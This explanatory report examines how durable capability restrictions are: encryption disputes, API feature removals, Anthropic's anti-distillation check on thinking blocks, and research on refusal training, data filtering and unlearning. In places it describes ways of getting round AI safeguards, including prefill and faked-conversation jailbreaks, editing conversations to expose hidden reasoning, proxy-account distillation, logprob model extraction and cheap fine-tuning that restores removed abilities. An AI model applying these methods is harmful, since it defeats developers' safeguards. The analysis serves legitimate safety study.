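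Governments that wanted a central list had trouble building one. Apple restricted how ordinary iPhone apps could use Bluetooth in the background, and it refused France's request to relax the restriction. Britain tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight, found that it detected only 4% of nearby iPhones, and switched to the Apple and Google system. Singapore got around the restriction by distributing Bluetooth tokens that worked without a phone.

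Two companies had thus decided how elected governments could trace a disease, which is a serious objection even if they chose well. They also relied partly on rules, since their terms barred health apps on the system from collecting location data. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to upload a list of places they had visited.

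### When a court orders new software

Google and OpenAI faced demands for data, but in 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software. The FBI did not know the passcode to an iPhone that belonged to the employer of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone imposed delays after wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. In February a magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply a version of its operating system without these limits.

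The limits mattered because the passcode was short. By Apple's figures, the phone's hardware needed about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so a computer could have tried all the four-digit codes in

10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Six digits would have taken 22 hours. The encryption itself was sound, but the protection for a short code lay largely in software, and an iPhone accepts new system software if Apple has signed it. Apple could therefore undo its own design, and for that reason the FBI had something to ask for.

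Apple refused. It argued that the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers, did not allow a judge to make a company weaken its own product. It also argued that other agencies would soon want the same software. Another magistrate judge, in Brooklyn, accepted the legal argument in a drug case that month. The FBI dropped its demand in March after an outside party unlocked the phone. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the unlocking cost $900,000, which many governments but few users could afford.

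The case ended without a binding answer, so it is uncertain whether an American court could order Google to bring Location History back to its servers. Since 1994 Congress has required phone carriers to build their networks so that the authorities can tap calls, but the law exempts online information services. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, might give the government another way to compel a company to add a missing capability.

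### Britain and Apple's encrypted backups

British law gives the government a more direct power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to assist investigations. Liberty (2026), a civil rights group that is challenging the power in court, says these notices can require a company to remove or weaken encryption, and that the company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one.

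In January 2025, Apple received a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. Apple normally holds the keys to iCloud backups and photos, so it can unlock them when the law requires. With the setting on, only the user's devices hold those keys. Computer Weekly reported, citing a tribunal document, that the notice applied to iCloud users worldwide.

EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, says Apple had to choose between building a backdoor, a hidden way round the encryption, and withdrawing the setting from British users. Apple withdrew it in February 2025. This could not satisfy an order about users everywhere, but it gave the British government much of what it wanted at home. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have effectively complied.

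The US government then intervened. On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September covering only British users. American pressure seems to have narrowed the demand without protecting people in Britain.

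The courts have not yet decided whether any of this was lawful. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On November 19 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's argument that even confirming that a notice existed would harm national security. The notice's contents remain secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple will question whether the Act can be used to regulate the security a company offers its customers, and whether the interference with their rights is proportionate.

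A government spokesperson compared iCloud to a home, a parcel or a car, all of which police can search with a judge's permission, and said that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it has had for years. The government argues that such decisions should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The Pentagon made much the same complaint about Anthropic, and it is a reasonable one when a single company's setting can put evidence beyond the reach of every court.

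If Apple keeps the keys on its servers, the police can obtain them, but so can a thief who breaks in, a dishonest employee or another state with its own legal demands. American phone carriers also had a way to give police information under court orders. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into carriers and copied information that police had requested this way.

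The secrecy also makes it hard to judge how often companies refuse. Apple's dispute became public through press leaks and because a feature disappeared from people's phones. A company that quietly built a backdoor would leave no such trace and would be forbidden to mention it, so the known cases probably overstate how often companies refuse.

Some British users still have the protection. Apple cannot switch it off for them because their devices hold the keys. It has said that they will have to switch it off themselves to keep using their iCloud accounts. As of November 21, 2026, twenty-one months after Apple withdrew the feature, new users in the UK could not switch it on, and Apple had not announced a deadline for existing users to switch it off.

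## How well do API restrictions hold against determined developers?

Developers can write software that rebuilds a missing capability from whatever the vendor still offers, and run it thousands of times. Unlike a government, they cannot order the vendor to restore the capability. Many AI vendors sell to developers through an API, which lets the vendors remove more specific features than a screen interface would.

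### What an API exposes

A vendor can restrict four parts of an API. The examples below come from an invented API for the interview assistant.

| Part | What it is | Example | Possible removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | An address that performs one task | Summarise an interview | No endpoint that compares two candidates |
| Parameter | A setting sent with a request | The language of the summary | No setting that asks for a score |
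| Returned field | One item in the reply | A relevance number for each answer | No relevance number |
| State | What carries over from one call to the next | A session that covers several interviews | A new session for every candidate |

Suppose the vendor uses the relevance numbers to choose which answers to quote. A developer notices that strong candidates tend to have high numbers and ranks candidates by their averages. The vendor can forbid this, but it cannot see what a customer's program does with a number after it leaves the server. If the vendor deletes the field from the API's responses, no program receives the number. The vendor then doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions, but a developer who only wanted to highlight useful passages loses the number too.

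The API runs on the vendor's server, so developers cannot restore a field the vendor has removed. They need another source for the data, such as saved copies, a rival product or another part of the same API.

Removing an endpoint does little to restrict a language model, because developers can send any request through an endpoint that accepts free text, just as users can through a text box on a screen. Vendors have instead restricted parameters, returned fields and state.

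### Facebook and friends' data

Until 2014, a Facebook app could collect data on people who had never used the app. When someone installed a quiz app, it could ask that person for access to their friends' likes, birthdays and home towns, and the API returned them. Facebook's rules forbade developers from selling the data or passing it on.

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, broke that rule. He used a personality quiz app to gather data for a company linked to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook later estimated that it had exposed the data of up to 87 million people, or about 320 per installation.

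In April 2014 Facebook announced that new apps would no longer get friends' data, and it gave existing apps a year to adapt. After that, an app that requested a user's friend list received only the friends who also used the app. This limit was still in force in 2025. A quiz like Kogan's, written in 2016, would have collected data about the people who took it and very little about anyone else.

The change did not remove data that developers had already copied. In December 2015 the Guardian reported that Kogan's data had reached Cambridge Analytica. Facebook demanded that the holders delete it and relied on their assurances that they had. In March 2018 the Observer and The New York Times reported that copies still existed.

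Facebook also made exceptions for some developers, which a vendor can usually do when it switches off a field. The company told Congress in 2018 that it had given about 60 companies extra time. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in 2019 that some developers had kept access until June 2018.

Some people who wanted Facebook data turned to scraping, which uses a program that imitates ordinary visitors to collect information from a website. By 2019, scrapers had abused Facebook's tool for finding friends by phone number, matching numbers to the profiles of about 533 million users. Ireland's data protection authority fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €265 million over this in 2022. Scraping did not fully replace the old API, because it mostly yielded names, phone numbers and whatever profiles displayed, while the API had also returned friends' likes in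 a tidy format. Scrapers also had to evade technical limits and risk being sued.

### Emotion and gender in Azure Face

Microsoft's Azure Face service finds faces in photographs. Developers could once also request estimates of each person's age and gender, and scores for eight emotions such as anger and contempt. In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew these fields from new customers, along with others such as hair and make-up, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of reading them from faces across different populations, and the risk of discrimination.

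Microsoft made an exception for accessibility by letting its Seeing AI app, which describes the surroundings to blind people, keep using the withdrawn fields. By 2025 Microsoft's documentation listed emotion and gender as retired, while age, smile, facial hair, hair and make-up were available to customers whose use Microsoft had approved. The service still returned details such as head position and whether a person wore glasses.

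Customers could keep results they had already saved, as with Facebook, but old emotion scores are of little use for judging new faces. The bigger weakness was that customers could switch to a competitor. In 2025 Amazon's Rekognition still returned gender, an age range and emotions, at a list price of about $1 per thousand images. Scoring 10,000 applicants' photographs would have cost a firm about $10, plus a developer's time to connect the new service.

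So Microsoft stopped supplying these inferences, but they remained easy to get from other vendors. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, whichever vendor supplies them. A European employer who switches from Microsoft to Amazon therefore regains access to the emotion field but can't legally use it on staff outside those exceptions.

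### Output probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. Some APIs return the highest of these probabilities with each answer. Developers use them to judge how confident a model is, for example when it sorts customer complaints into categories.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that such APIs also revealed part of the model itself. For less than $20 in queries, they recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. One layer is a small part of a model and is not enough to make a working copy, but OpenAI had kept even the layer's size secret.

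The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. The cheapest method had combined the returned probabilities with a parameter that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI stopped the parameter from affecting the returned probabilities, so developers kept both features and lost only a combined use that few of them needed.

This removal was very narrow. Extraction was still possible in principle, since Carlini and colleagues also described more expensive methods that did not use the returned probabilities. But a rival who might pay $20 out of curiosity to learn one layer of an old model would be less likely to pay many times that.

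### The end of prefill

Until early 2026, developers using Anthropic's Claude models could write the first words of an answer and have the model continue from there. This feature, called prefill, was useful for formatting, because an answer that starts with an opening bracket and the label "name" will usually continue as data that a program can read. But a user could also start the answer as if Claude had already agreed to a harmful request.

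Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, no longer accepts prefill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls the feature "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", but it describes the removal only as part of an API change and does not explicitly give misuse as the reason. Vendors also withdraw parameters for other reasons. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests that force it to use a particular tool, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, explains that forcing a tool makes the model skip its reasoning.

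After the change, an API user can still try a related method, which is to send Claude an invented conversation in which it has already cooperated with misuse, hoping it will continue. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was vulnerable to this, though less so than other models.

Honest developers quickly noticed the removal of prefill. ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that it had happened without a deprecation period, the usual warning before a feature ends. Other software had relied on prefill without its users knowing. One user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported in the forum post *Bug* that Claude sessions crashed partway through a task after using 130 credits. Agno, which makes a framework for building AI agents, released a fix in April, described in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*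 (2026).

These workarounds imitate prefill without fully restoring it. ProAndMax's software, for example, turns the developer's opening words into an instruction to start the reply with them. Claude will normally comply if the words begin a list of names, but it can refuse if they agree to something harmful. The workaround therefore restores most of the legitimate use of prefill but much less of the misuse.

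### What a thinking block is and what the API checks

Anthropic's most elaborate API restriction so far targets distillation, which is training one model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic forbids outsiders from distilling Claude without permission. It argues that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards that limit them in the original.

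Claude's reasoning is especially valuable for this because it shows how the model reaches an answer. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's help page on the change, defines a thinking block as a record of the reasoning that Claude may produce while working on a response. The API gives developers encrypted thinking blocks, which they cannot read but need to send back so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning.

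Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, that the model retains nothing between requests, so the program re-sends the whole conversation each time. Developers therefore hold the conversation history, and until recently they could edit it freely.

A conversation under the new check works as follows:

1. The developer sends standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of tools and a first question.
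2. Claude returns an answer and an encrypted thinking block.
3. The developer adds a second question and sends the whole conversation back, including the block.
4. The API compares the instructions, tools and messages before the block with those that originally produced it. If they match, Claude can use its earlier reasoning.
5. If anything has changed, the request fails with an error. A developer can choose to have the API drop the block instead, along with every later thinking block, and Claude then answers without them.

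Anthropic introduced the check because encryption alone didn't keep the reasoning hidden. Claude has to read the decrypted block, so a user could edit the conversation before the block to get Claude to print the reasoning. According to Anthropic, this technique was publicly documented and common in large distillation campaigns.

The check is hard to classify as either a removal or a rule. For a developer on an affected account, it works like a removal, because it compares two versions of a conversation and rejects any difference, however innocently an edit is worded. Clever wording can mislead a classifier, which only estimates whether a request is an attempt at distillation. But the check also resembles automatic enforcement of a rule, since Anthropic could switch it off and the old edits would work again.

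Anthropic also uses classifiers. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that the model may decline requests that push it to reproduce its internal reasoning in an answer. In September 2026 the company began charging again for some of these refusals because it had measured few false alarms in that category.

### Which accounts and models the check covers

Anthropic introduced the check with Claude Fable 5.1, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* for September 1, 2026. It added the check to three more models over the next five weeks and extended it to older accounts with its two newest models on November 9.

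| Model | API accounts created since August 31, 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Edited conversations fail | They still work, unless the developer opts in to the check |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Edited conversations fail | Edited conversations fail |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there, as one would expect if distillers keep opening accounts to replace banned ones. Starting there also gave established customers time to change their software. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the API recorded mismatches for older accounts on Fable 5.1 without acting on them. The company said early on that it planned to apply the restriction to every account on future models.

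The drawback is that accounts opened in July 2026 allow uses of Opus 5.5 that accounts opened in September do not. A distiller who has or can buy old accounts can still use the old method on four models. The extension in November ended this only for the strongest models.

Thinking blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that created them or in a linked one, such as another account belonging to the same company. Distillers who lose an account can therefore no longer carry its reasoning to a new one. The restriction also protects ordinary customers, because someone who finds a leaked transcript cannot use an unlinked account to expose its reasoning.

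The other restriction limits which models can read a reasoning block. Opus 5.5 cannot read blocks from Fable 5.1, for example, so the API drops them when a conversation switches to Opus 5.5. One of Anthropic's listed measures against distillation is to limit moving reasoning to less capable models with weaker safeguards.

### Which honest integrations broke

The check affected developers whose programs edit earlier parts of a conversation, often for good reasons. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps did not have to change anything.

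| Legitimate edit | Why developers do it | What Anthropic offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing old messages with a summary (compaction) | To keep a long task within the model's limits | A summary made by the API |
| Inserting a reminder and deleting it later | To guide a single answer | A message that expires but stays in the record |
| Adding or removing tools partway through | To match the tools to the current step | New messages that change the tools |

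Compaction is probably the most common reason programs needed changes. OpenRouter notes that a program can safely replace the entire conversation with one summary, but may fail if it summarises only the older messages and keeps recent ones with their thinking blocks.

A toolmaker whose software runs on its customers' accounts could test it on its own older account, see no error and release it. Its customers with new accounts would then be the first to hit the check. Anthropic warned developers about this and let any account turn on the check for testing.

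Deleting sensitive text has also become more disruptive. In its developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic tells developers who remove secrets or personal data from a conversation to remove every thinking block after the point where the data first appeared. Suppose an interview tool lets Claude read a transcript and then deletes a sentence about a candidate's religion. The tool can still delete the sentence, but Claude loses all its reasoning from after it read that sentence and may have to repeat work. A careful vendor would delete the sentence before giving Claude the transcript.

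In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code kept clearing the model's earlier thinking from some sessions. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that this made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". Developers who let the API drop thinking blocks may see similar effects. Anthropic also warns that dropping them can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude produces, which customers pay for.

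Enforcement has varied among the companies that sell access to Claude. OpenRouter first said its traffic was exempt from the check on Fable 5.1, but later told developers that the result depends on which provider serves the request. It said some providers already return the error and the rest could start. As with the Grok image editor, an edit to the same model could be rejected on one service and accepted on another.

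### What the distillation figures show

Anthropic's published figures on several distillation campaigns all come from its own detection systems. Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to draw attention to the problem, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. It says it attributed the first three campaigns with high confidence, partly from technical traces that matched specific staff.

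| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | More than 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba, first disclosure | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 |
| Alibaba, second disclosure | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). For Alibaba, the earlier count comes from Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, its dates from ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026), and the later count from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding the counts would include some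 exchanges twice, and the difference between the counts does not measure growth.

Anthropic's prohibitions did not stop the laboratories from distilling Claude. Anthropic did not offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms banned distillation everywhere, but the laboratories bought access from proxy services, which spread the requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

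Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity up to August 2026, and Anthropic introduced the check on preserved thinking on September 1, so the volumes it reports can't yet be used to judge the check. The volumes also include ordinary questions and answers, which the check doesn't affect, so even a successful restriction might barely change the totals.

The check's likely effects depend on how a distiller extracts data from the model. On a new account, it stops a distiller from using an edited conversation to expose an encrypted reasoning block on the affected models. Reconstructing the reasoning in other ways has probably become harder. DeepSeek, for instance, had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Reasoning written this way may differ from what Claude actually did, and Anthropic has built detectors for such requests.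 Anyone who can keep enough accounts open can still collect plain answers.

A rough calculation suggests how much a large company would tolerate. Suppose that each of the 151 million exchanges sent Claude 2,000 tokens and received 1,000, and that the distiller paid the price of Opus 4.8, which is $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million received:

151 million × (2,000 × $5 + 1,000 × $25) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $5.3 million

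If the restriction tripled the number of exchanges needed for equally useful data, the cost would rise to about $16 million. That might stop a small start-up, but Alibaba has annual revenue of more than $100 billion. The real cost may have been lower, because distillers often exploited programmes for students, researchers and start-ups. For a company that large, the quality of the data and the risk of detection probably matter more than the price.

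Distillers can also turn to other models, and they have a reason to do so if one provider hides its reasoning better than the others. Some of Anthropic's industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, so these distillers were already using more than one provider. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of extracting capabilities from American models. It adds that the published figures do not show how much China's AI sector depends on the practice.

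Anthropic could measure some of this by comparing accounts opened shortly before and after August 31, which used the same models under different restrictions. It could check how often each group tried to edit conversations and how many accounts in each it later banned for distillation. Distillers may have skewed the comparison by deliberately moving to older accounts, but Anthropic could detect that move from a sudden rise in edits from those accounts.

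Proxy services remain the harder problem, though a later change by Anthropic may help with the legitimate resellers they hide among. Since October 20, 2026, Anthropic has let companies that resell API access identify which customer each request comes from, so it can ban one customer without cutting off the reseller's whole organisation. But a proxy service that profits from distillers has little reason to identify them.

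## How durable is a capability removed from the model itself?

API restrictions leave all of a model's abilities in place, and they do not work for a company that releases the weights for download. Such a company can instead try to release a model that lacks the unwanted ability. Developers can leave the relevant material out of the training data, edit the ability out of a finished model, or train the model so that the ability sits in a separate part they can switch off or delete.

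Fine-tuning is the main threat to all three. Researchers test a removal by fine-tuning the model on the removed subject and measuring how much training brings the ability back. Most use harmless subjects, such as medicine, Wikipedia's biology articles or the programming language Perl, in place of dangerous ones.

### Why a refusal leaves the ability in place

In refusal training, developers train a model on many unwanted requests paired with refusals, until it declines similar requests. This changes when the model uses an ability but leaves the ability in its weights.

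In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse 159 geography questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" Both versions refused every one. They then had a weaker model suggest possible answers, and measured how strongly the refusing models leaned towards "Yes" when asked about each suggestion. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the refusing models favoured it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model, so they could evidently still recognise most of the facts. This method would not have helped an attacker, though, because the weaker model's most frequent suggestion was right slightly more often overall than theirs.

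It also takes very little fine-tuning to remove the refusals themselves. In another experiment, Proud and Fram trained six models to refuse questions about film directors, three of them with extra protection against a known attack. Eight steps of fine-tuning cut each model's refusal rate to 20% or less.

### How data filtering works

A model cannot recite facts it never read. The best-known test of this idea comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, who tried to train language models without specialised biology that might help someone cause harm. To measure the result, they used a public set of exam-style questions on related but harmless topics. Their filter has two stages:

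1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. About 92% pass at this stage.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to be about the unwanted subject. The program discards those that score above a threshold.

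The keyword search takes little computing, and the classifier keeps harmless documents that happen to use the same words. Together they needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the models.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered or unfiltered text. Their strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, more than 8% of the total. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On general tests they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

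The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on two passes through the 24,453 documents, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted the attack better than models with the strongest of those safeguards. In an easier test, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the older safeguard but didn't bring back any of the filtered knowledge. This matters to honest companies, which often fine-tune open models on their own documents.

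Filtering works much better for some abilities than others. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can learn from almost any text. If so, the interview assistant's vendor could not filter out the ability to rank candidates, because people compare things in nearly every kind of text.

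### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included. A user who has the right document can therefore get around the filter without fine-tuning, and a model with a search tool can do the same by finding the document itself.

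The researchers point out that such a user gains little, since anyone who can find the document can read it. That is fair for a single fact, but a model that explains ten difficult papers and combines their findings would still save the reader a lot of work.

Circuit breaking, another safeguard, partly closes this gap. This extra training disrupts the model's internal processing of text on the unwanted subject, so the model does poorly even when the prompt contains the answer. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted attacks that supplied the abstracts, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

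### Filtering words instead of whole documents

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text. A news report about a war may contain one paragraph on a disease, and a document-level filter has to keep or discard the entire report. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used a classifier that flags individual tokens. They then either left the flagged tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker.

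Researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering the training data became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, a model trained with medical tokens replaced by blank markers was so poor at medical text that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost little of their knowledge of biology.

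A model that lacks medical knowledge may still try to answer medical questions. One filtered model listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. In a product, that could be worse than a refusal, so Rathi and Radford tested whether they could still train the filtered models to refuse. The token-filtered model trained with blank markers refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore add refusal training to a token-filtered model, and an attacker who removes the refusals will still find little medical knowledge in it.

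*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also uses the documents that a filter throws away. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text. Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. For models with 1 billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens after document filtering, 0.23 million after token filtering and 2.09 million after the new method. That is a twentyfold improvement on document filtering, but 2 million tokens is still only a few hundred papers.

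### Protein models and an $80 recovery

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. Biologists use these models to predict how proteins behave. The models are small, and developers typically release their weights.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Like Rathi and Radford, they found that filtering had more effect on larger models. Larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations, but the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on all other proteins.

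The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, the computing cost between $47 and $79, a range because the researchers checked the model's progress only at intervals. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on the missing ones.

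Recovery cost more for larger models. By the same conversion, it cost less than 15 cents for the two smallest models and about $14 for one with 650 million parameters. Larger models need more computation per token and have more lost capability to recover. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If it kept growing in proportion to size, which nobody has tested, a model with 300 billion parameters would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000 to restore, enough to deter a curious student but hardly a company or a state.

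### How 10,000 steps can cost less than $100

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. This sounds hard to reconcile with 10,000 steps of resistance, but a step is cheap. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the whole attack needed

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

One H100, a common AI chip, can do about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second at the efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assume. It would finish in about 10 hours, at about four seconds per step, and would cost about $42 at $4 an hour. Maiwald and colleagues estimate $50, using the running time that O'Brien and colleagues reported and a more expensive chip.

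The number of steps is useful for comparing safeguards. An earlier safeguard that failed after 300 steps would have cost a little over $1 to undo on the same model, so filtering made the attack more than 30 times as expensive. But the attack still costs very little compared with the original training, which used 1,800 times as many tokens. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They stopped at about 10,000 steps, so a complete recovery may take longer, but an attack twice as long would still cost less than $100.

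The next table puts several experiments on the same price scale. The dollar figures for the first three rows apply the calculation above.

| Experiment | Parameters | Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Document filtering | 0.10 million | Under 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Filtering plus backward steps | 2.09 million | About 4 cents |
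| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Document filtering | 305 million (end of the test) | About $42 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Filtering of viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | $47 to $79 |

The token counts differ so widely partly because the experiments set different targets. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a filtered model needed to predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. Some of that improvement probably came from learning how such papers are written. Answering specialised questions, the target in *Deep Ignorance*, takes more training. The first row therefore doesn't show that a model can be taught medicine for a cent.

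There is also some doubt about how much of the resistance comes from the missing data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the difference in recovery between the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models can disappear depending on how the weights are represented.

### What data and skill add to the price

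None of these figures include the cost of the training material. O'Brien and colleagues used documents that other researchers had already assembled, along with tests, for more than $200,000. They expect that good data will often be the main obstacle and could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, plus experts' time. When an attacker has to pay for such data, rebuilding the capability costs hundreds of times the computing bill. Nobody has measured how well fine-tuning works with cheaper material, so it is unclear how good the data has to be.

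Most of the relevant data for protein models is already in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves. They found that models trained without data on a family of viruses did not learn that family's patterns from other families, so withholding a narrow set of data could make a difference.

Skill matters too, because some people who want a missing ability do not know how to fine-tune a model. But one person who does can upload the restored model for everyone else. An attacker may not need to restore the filtered model at all if another open model has the ability. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were by design weaker than other open models of their size, so there would be little reason to attack them except for research.

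### Why unlearning is easy to reverse

Filtering has to happen before training, which for a large model costs many millions of dollars. If tests on the finished model then reveal a dangerous ability, the developer would much rather edit that model than start again. Unlearning promises to make this possible:

1. The developer collects some text on the unwanted subject and some text on subjects to keep.
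2. It trains the model further with two aims, to disrupt its processing of the unwanted text and to leave its processing of the other text unchanged. One common method, known as RMU, pushes the numbers inside the model towards a random pattern whenever it reads the unwanted text.
3. It stops when the ability is gone, ideally before related skills suffer.

Proud and Fram tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl without harming its related skills in Python and Bash. They tested the model by running the programs it wrote. When they edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems it solved declined slowly at first, then fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. Three of another five runs damaged the model's Bash ability too badly before reaching the target for Perl. Adding Bash to the material the model was meant to retain did not help, and all five further runs had the same problem.

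Editing a single layer did less collateral damage, and all five runs removed more than half of the model's Perl performance without exceeding the limits on that damage. But after fine-tuning on just eight examples, each of the five models regained at least half of what it had lost. Eight examples take almost no effort to write and almost no computing to train on, so neither is an obstacle to restoring the capability.

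Unlearned facts were often still accessible without any fine-tuning. In some geography experiments, Proud and Fram applied RMU near the end of the network. The edited models became much worse at completing a sentence with the right place name, but they still favoured the right answer for every fact tested in a "Yes" or "No" format. A developer who checked only one format could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

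Even saving the model can undo part of the removal. Developers usually train with 32-bit numbers and release a copy rounded to 16 bits, and the rounding can erase very small edits. In two early runs to remove Perl ability, the saved copies lost only between about one-seventh and half as much of that ability as the training versions, judged by how likely they were to produce correct programs. Developers therefore have to test the exact copy they plan to release.

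Proud and Fram tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on harmless subjects, and better methods may appear. But their results agree with earlier work. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites tests in which unlearning was no more robust than refusal training, because both mainly hid the knowledge. A likely reason is that a model stores related skills in the same weights. Perl and Bash have a lot in common, so a deep edit to remove Perl also damages Bash, while a shallow one leaves most of Perl intact.

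### Giving an ability its own part of the model

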